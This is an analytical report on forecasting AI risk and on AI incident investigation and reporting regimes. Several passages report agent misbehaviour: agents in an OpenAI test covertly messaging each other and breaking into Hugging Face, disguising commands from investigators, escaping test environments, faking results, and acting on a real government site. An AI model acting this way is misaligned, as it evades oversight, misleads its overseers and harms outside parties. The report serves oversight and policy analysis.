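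The few results so far show a decline. In Anthropic's simulated break-in, the rate of harmful actions fell from about 80% for Mythos 5 to about 30% for two newer models, but this is only one scenario from one company.

People who see AI as an ordinary technology should expect the fall to continue, since developers can correct faults they can see. Many of those worried about misalignment expect a rise as developers train models harder to finish long tasks by any means. A sustained rise would therefore count against the first view, but a fall would count against only some versions of the second, because some of those worried expect more capable models to hide their misbehaviour. The indicator's main weakness is that a developer can train a model to behave well in familiar tests. Outside researchers could reduce this problem by keeping the test situations secret and replacing them regularly.

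### Large harms and slow responses

For large harms, the 2026 panel's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage is as good as any. Investigators have not yet publicly attributed an event on that scale to AI. The panel's medians imply roughly a 16% chance of one by 2031, so a question with that deadline would probably resolve no and change few minds. Superforecasters also gave a higher chance than experts of such an event by 2050, which is the reverse of the expected order. A disaster is at least hard to fake, although a company can dispute its part in one.

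The speed of institutional responses is much easier to observe. One could count the days between a developer receiving a serious warning and telling the public, and then the days until it or a government makes a binding change. The concerned participants of 2023 thought regulation would substantially reduce the risk, so the speed of these responses affects their estimates. They would also tend to predict delay, because a company that stops to investigate loses ground to its competitors. Those who expect society to adapt to AI as it did to earlier technologies would predict a prompt response once the harm is visible.

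AI companies' record of catching and responding to problems in 2026 is mixed. Anthropic did not find a January break-in until August, but both it and OpenAI reported slowing part of their training within months of the summer's incidents. Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for research acceleration. If she is right, the company's response will be a further test, because anyone can see how long it takes to acknowledge the crossing and what it does next.

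Response time alone can be misleading, because a company can respond quickly with a press release, and a slow response to a false alarm may be the right one. A fair comparison would need a list of acceptable actions, written before the warning, and some judgement of how serious the warning was.

### What the rival camps want to watch

The *AI 2027* team has changed its preferred measure as the evidence changed. *AI 2027* originally used METR's time horizon to predict when AI would automate programming. In August the team said they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, and in November METR's estimate of overall acceleration influenced them more than anything else. Epoch AI describes the AI Digest's survey as tracking something like an "AI 2027 worldview". About half the survey's questions concern benchmarks related to AI research, and the rest concern real-world effects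 such as revenue, public concern and increases in OpenAI's risk ratings.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, put more weight on what happens when AI is used outside benchmarks. They expect its effects to arrive gradually, as people and organisations work out how to use it. Kapoor called METR's more creative evaluations a welcome change, according to Newsroom America, and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. Naam's comparison applies the same idea inside AI companies, where he would rather count the real work that models finish than extrapolate from benchmark results.

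These proposals are more alike than the forecasts behind them. Both camps distrust scores on tidy tasks and want evidence about real work, most of which only the companies have. In a 2025 joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, writers from both camps agreed that most existing benchmarks would probably saturate soon, that companies should be more open about what they are building, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself without the public knowing. So both camps have already named research acceleration as something to watch, though they expect different results.

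The scores below are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Indicator | Resolves in time | Cause can be established | Camps differ | Either outcome informative | Hard to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of AI research by AI | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Length of tasks models complete alone | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Rate of serious unintended actions in real use | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
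| Change in that rate as models improve | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Large harms traced to AI | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Speed of institutional response | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |

None of the six indicators passes every test. Research speed-up is the best one to write out in full, because careful rules can make the measure harder to game. Task length is a worse choice because the two camps don't disagree about it, and no rule can change that.

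### One indicator in full

The question is whether, in the second half of 2027, AI will make progress at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI at least three times as fast as it used to be. It would resolve yes if one of these companies met all of the following criteria:

- Its best model, released or not, gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index (Epoch AI's combined measure of many benchmarks) at least three times as fast between 1 July and 31 December 2027 as the company's best models did between March 2024 and October 2025.
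- The ratio was still at least 3 after an outside evaluator, with access to internal records, had removed the effects of faster growth in computing power and staff.
- Researchers who didn't know whether a person or a model had designed each new AI evaluation found at least one in ten of the model's designs useful.
- The evaluator published the ratio and its margin of error, whatever else the company redacted.

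The answer would be due by 31 March 2028. The question would be void if a company or government had deliberately slowed development, because Lifland and colleagues' forecasts assume nobody does. It would also be void if the evaluator couldn't get enough access to reach a verdict, because otherwise a company could produce a "no" by refusing to cooperate.

Each side would then sign a statement of what it expected and how it would change its mind. No one has made these commitments. The forecasts below are invented, but they start from the median risk estimates at the end of the 2023 study and are consistent with Bayes' rule.

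| | Sceptic | Concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe by 2100, before the result | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that the question resolves yes | 10% | 55% |
| Risk if it resolves yes | 0.5% | 26% |
| Risk if it resolves no | 0.08% | 12.7% |

The sceptic's estimate would be about six times as high after a "yes" as after a "no". That is close to the fivefold difference that the 2026 panel's median expert saw between rapid and slow progress. The concerned participant's estimate would be only about twice as high, but would move much further in percentage points.

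The disagreement is now 0.461 on the logarithmic measure behind the value of discrimination. It would rise to 0.470 after a "yes" and fall to 0.285 after a "no". Combining the two sides' odds of a "yes" gives a probability of 27%, so the expected disagreement afterwards is 0.335. That is a fall of about 27%, compared with about 5% for the median pair on the best shared question of 2023. In percentage points the expected fall is smaller, about 19%, from a gap of 19.9 points to 16.1. A "no" would narrow the gap to 12.6 points, but a "yes" would widen it to 25.5, even though the sceptic's estimate of the risk would quadruple.

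## Who decides that an event counts?

Whoever writes a forecasting question has to guess what form the event will take. If the guess is wrong, the two sides can end up arguing about whether the wording covers what happened.

In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2030. The survey closed on 10 June. Two days later the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The institute ruled that the suspension didn't meet its criterion, because Anthropic had already released both models.

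That ruling follows the wording, but anyone who had forecast an early restriction could reasonably object that a government had stepped in, which may be what the question was meant to test. Fortune (2026) reported that the order effectively took both models off the market, and that the government then worked with Anthropic on their security before they became available again. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, also describes the order as forcing the models out of public access.

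Other forecasting sites had worded similar questions differently. Manifold's *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model* counts restrictions on models that are already out, but only those two companies' models. Metaculus' *Will the US restrict access outside the US to some APIs* (2023) covered foreign access specifically, but its deadline passed at the end of 2025, less than six months before the order. Forecasters there had put the chance at 1.9%. They were right to think a restriction unlikely before the deadline, but Washington had restricted foreign access by June.

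### Words the two camps may read differently

Ambiguous wording can also produce a disagreement before anything has happened. The best shared indicator of 2023 was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. One reader of the results was unsure what "avoid shutdown" meant. It might mean that an AI can rent space from several cloud companies, so that other copies keep running if somebody deletes one, or that it can break into secure private computing clusters, which the reader thought would take a team of human engineers. The median pair of opponents put the chance of the finding at 15% and 31.5%. If the sceptic had the harder version in mind and the concerned participant the easier one, part of that gap came from interpreting the question differently.

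Another reader asked what it would mean for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future, which one group expected in 2045 and the other in 2450. People might defer to AI advisers that really represent their interests, or gradually turn themselves into artificial intelligences. Someone who counts those cases could give a much earlier date than someone who doesn't, even if they expect the same future.

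Causes are even harder to define. Lawyers distinguish a cause without which the harm wouldn't have happened from a "proximate" cause, which is connected closely enough to the harm for a court to hold someone responsible. Suppose AI finds a flaw, and a hurried repair brings down a bank's network. Without AI, the outage wouldn't have happened that day, but most people would blame the repair.

The 2026 panel disagreed about this too. Some forecasters thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial risks in their own right. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of this century's catastrophic risk to AI. That figure depends partly on how much AI involvement a forecaster thinks is enough to attribute a catastrophe to AI.

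One solution is to borrow the fraction of attributable risk from climate science. An event would count as AI-caused if every plausible estimate of the fraction were above 0.5, and as not AI-caused if every plausible estimate were below it. Anything else would stay unresolved, including Japan's data breaches in October, for which different baselines gave fractions from 0.39 to 0.92.

### Four ways to rule

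Mistaken rulings weaken the evidence most when the event is rare. If the concerned camp gives an event a 5% chance and the sceptics give it 0.5%, the event favours the concerned camp by a factor of ten if it happens. But if the judge is wrong one time in ten, whether or not the event happened, the chances of a "yes" ruling are 14% and 10.4%, and the factor falls to about 1.3. For an event with chances of 80% and 30%, the same error rate lowers the factor only from 2.7 to 2.2.

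Fixed criteria work best when they refer to a published number, such as the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI. Such criteria are easy to apply, and both sides can predict the ruling. Fixed criteria fail when the event takes a form nobody thought of, as happened in June, and each added clause is another place where that can happen.

A named evaluator such as METR can judge matters that no published statistic covers, such as whether a model's abilities hold up under realistic conditions. But the evaluator may need a developer's permission to see the evidence, and it may have shut down or changed its methods by the deadline. Both camps also have to agree to trust its judgment before they know the result.

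A panel can deal with surprises by voting. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes a "resolution council" to rule on questions with no other source for an answer. The 2023 "warning shots" question required 80% agreement from its panel of Open Philanthropy researchers, which is hard to reach. If the panel had ten members, each with an independent 75% chance of voting yes, it would reach the required nine votes only about 24% of the time. Sceptics might also distrust a "yes" from the staff of a foundation that had recommended many of the concerned participants.

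A jury drawn from both camps would make that complaint harder to sustain. Suppose it has three members from each side, and a "yes" needs two votes from each side. To use invented numbers, if the event really does count, each juror whose side benefits might vote yes 95% of the time, and each of the others 70%. The jury would then say yes 78% of the time. If the event doesn't count, and those jurors vote yes 40% and 5% of the time respectively, the jury would wrongly say yes only about 0.3% of the time. These results assume that jurors vote independently, whereas real jurors would influence each other. A "yes" would be very hard to dismiss, but the jury would sometimes fail to reach one when the event does count, so the lack of a "yes" shouldn't be read as a "no". A "no" should also need two votes from each side, and otherwise the jury should return no verdict.

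I expect it would work best to use published numbers where they exist and a mixed jury for cases the criteria don't cover. The jury would still need someone to establish the facts.

### What an attribution body would need

The closest thing to an AI accident investigation followed a July 2026 incident in which agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident.

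METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could cover. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training or a compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

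The investigation shows why access to logs is necessary but not enough. The team had about 1,300 transcripts, too long for three people to read, and relied heavily on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, the agents under investigation had disguised some of their commands as different ones. An attribution body would therefore need records that the agents can't alter. It would also need time. The investigators learned only on their third visit that a term they had taken for a phase of a project was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work.

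Investigators also need the model itself to rerun the incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. If OpenAI deleted it, nobody could rerun the incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

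The body should publish its method before it has a case, including what it will change in each rerun and what size of effect will count. Otherwise people will suspect that it chose the test after seeing the result.

The investigating body also needs a rule for choosing cases. Suppose companies report 200 incidents in a year, and there is money to investigate 30. The body could investigate the ten worst and 20 chosen at random from the other 190. If it found that misaligned AI had caused four of those 20, the best estimate for the 190 would be 38, with a plausible range from about 10 to 80. That range is wide, but investigating only the 30 worst incidents would give no basis for estimating how many of the others misaligned AI had caused.

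Independence is harder to arrange. METR's investigators write that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings. One reader objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms, and wanted investigators to have access and editorial freedom like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes.

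Independence from developers would not satisfy everybody. Two of the three investigators, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, also publish forecasts of AI progress. A sceptic who lost a bet because of the findings would object to this, although it doesn't make the findings wrong.

### Weather reports and crash reports

World Weather Attribution can publish within days because it works largely from weather records and climate models, and needs nobody's permission to investigate a heatwave. Crash investigators need the wreckage and the flight recorders, so the law gives them power to obtain both. The manufacturer's engineers usually help, but the NTSB runs the investigation and writes the report, which often takes more than a year. The NTSB names the probable cause of one crash, whereas World Weather Attribution estimates how much more likely a class of events has become.

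Evidence about AI events is more like the evidence in a crash investigation, because one company usually holds most of it. But forecasters also need the kind of answer the weather group gives, because explaining one blackout doesn't show whether AI has made blackouts more common. An AI body would need the legal powers of a crash board and some of the statistics of a weather group.

It could publish a provisional finding within weeks and a final one later, if questions set separate deadlines for the event and the ruling. The blackout indicator in the earlier example requires investigators to confirm the cause by the end of 2030. If the blackout happened in November 2030 and the investigation took 18 months, the question would resolve "no" even though AI had caused the blackout.

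### What exists in December 2026

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor depend heavily on news coverage, so they miss most of what companies don't disclose. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. None of these sources records how often agents behave well in similar situations, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

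Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point to a different gap. In June, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If a criminal released one, there might be no AI company with logs to hand over.

Companies still largely decide what, when and how to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 30 November 2026). The EU has gone furthest towards changing that. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and its AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for such models since 2 August 2026. The Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

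OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) consider the attack reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. The European Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were and what the companies changed afterwards, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. An open letter to EU leaders complains that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations.

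According to the law firm Cooley, an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed many of the separate duties for AI in "high-risk" uses. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI covered by existing EU product laws, 2 August 2028. The amendment also makes the AI Office the recipient of serious-incident reports about systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models.

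Since January 2026, California's law SB 53 has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. But state officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants rules on which data developers must keep, and independent investigations of serious cases, which the EU doesn't require either.

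The US federal government relies on companies' promises. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which creates no new legal requirements. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board.

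The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Their job is to assess whether a company's controls work, not to decide what caused an incident. Their work could still produce useful evidence, but each company will choose its own auditor.

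Federal incident reporting is at a similar stage. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The White House's AI task force responded that developers must report incidents immediately. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force put the defence official Emil Michael in charge of building a reporting system but discussed no new laws or rules. The following day, three federal agencies published incident practices that are also voluntary, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Reports to federal officials will help resolve forecasting questions only if somebody publishes the reports.

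Britain has not created a new duty to disclose AI risks and incidents. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said it would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover such disclosure, among other things. He has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law.

Some experts and legislators also want a permanent investigator. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported in September that experts wanted a new federal agency to investigate AI breakouts. In November, after a run of technology outages that month, members of both parties in Congress backed a bill to create a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). If the bill passes, the board's value for settling disputed questions will depend largely on whether it can compel companies to hand over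 logs and models.
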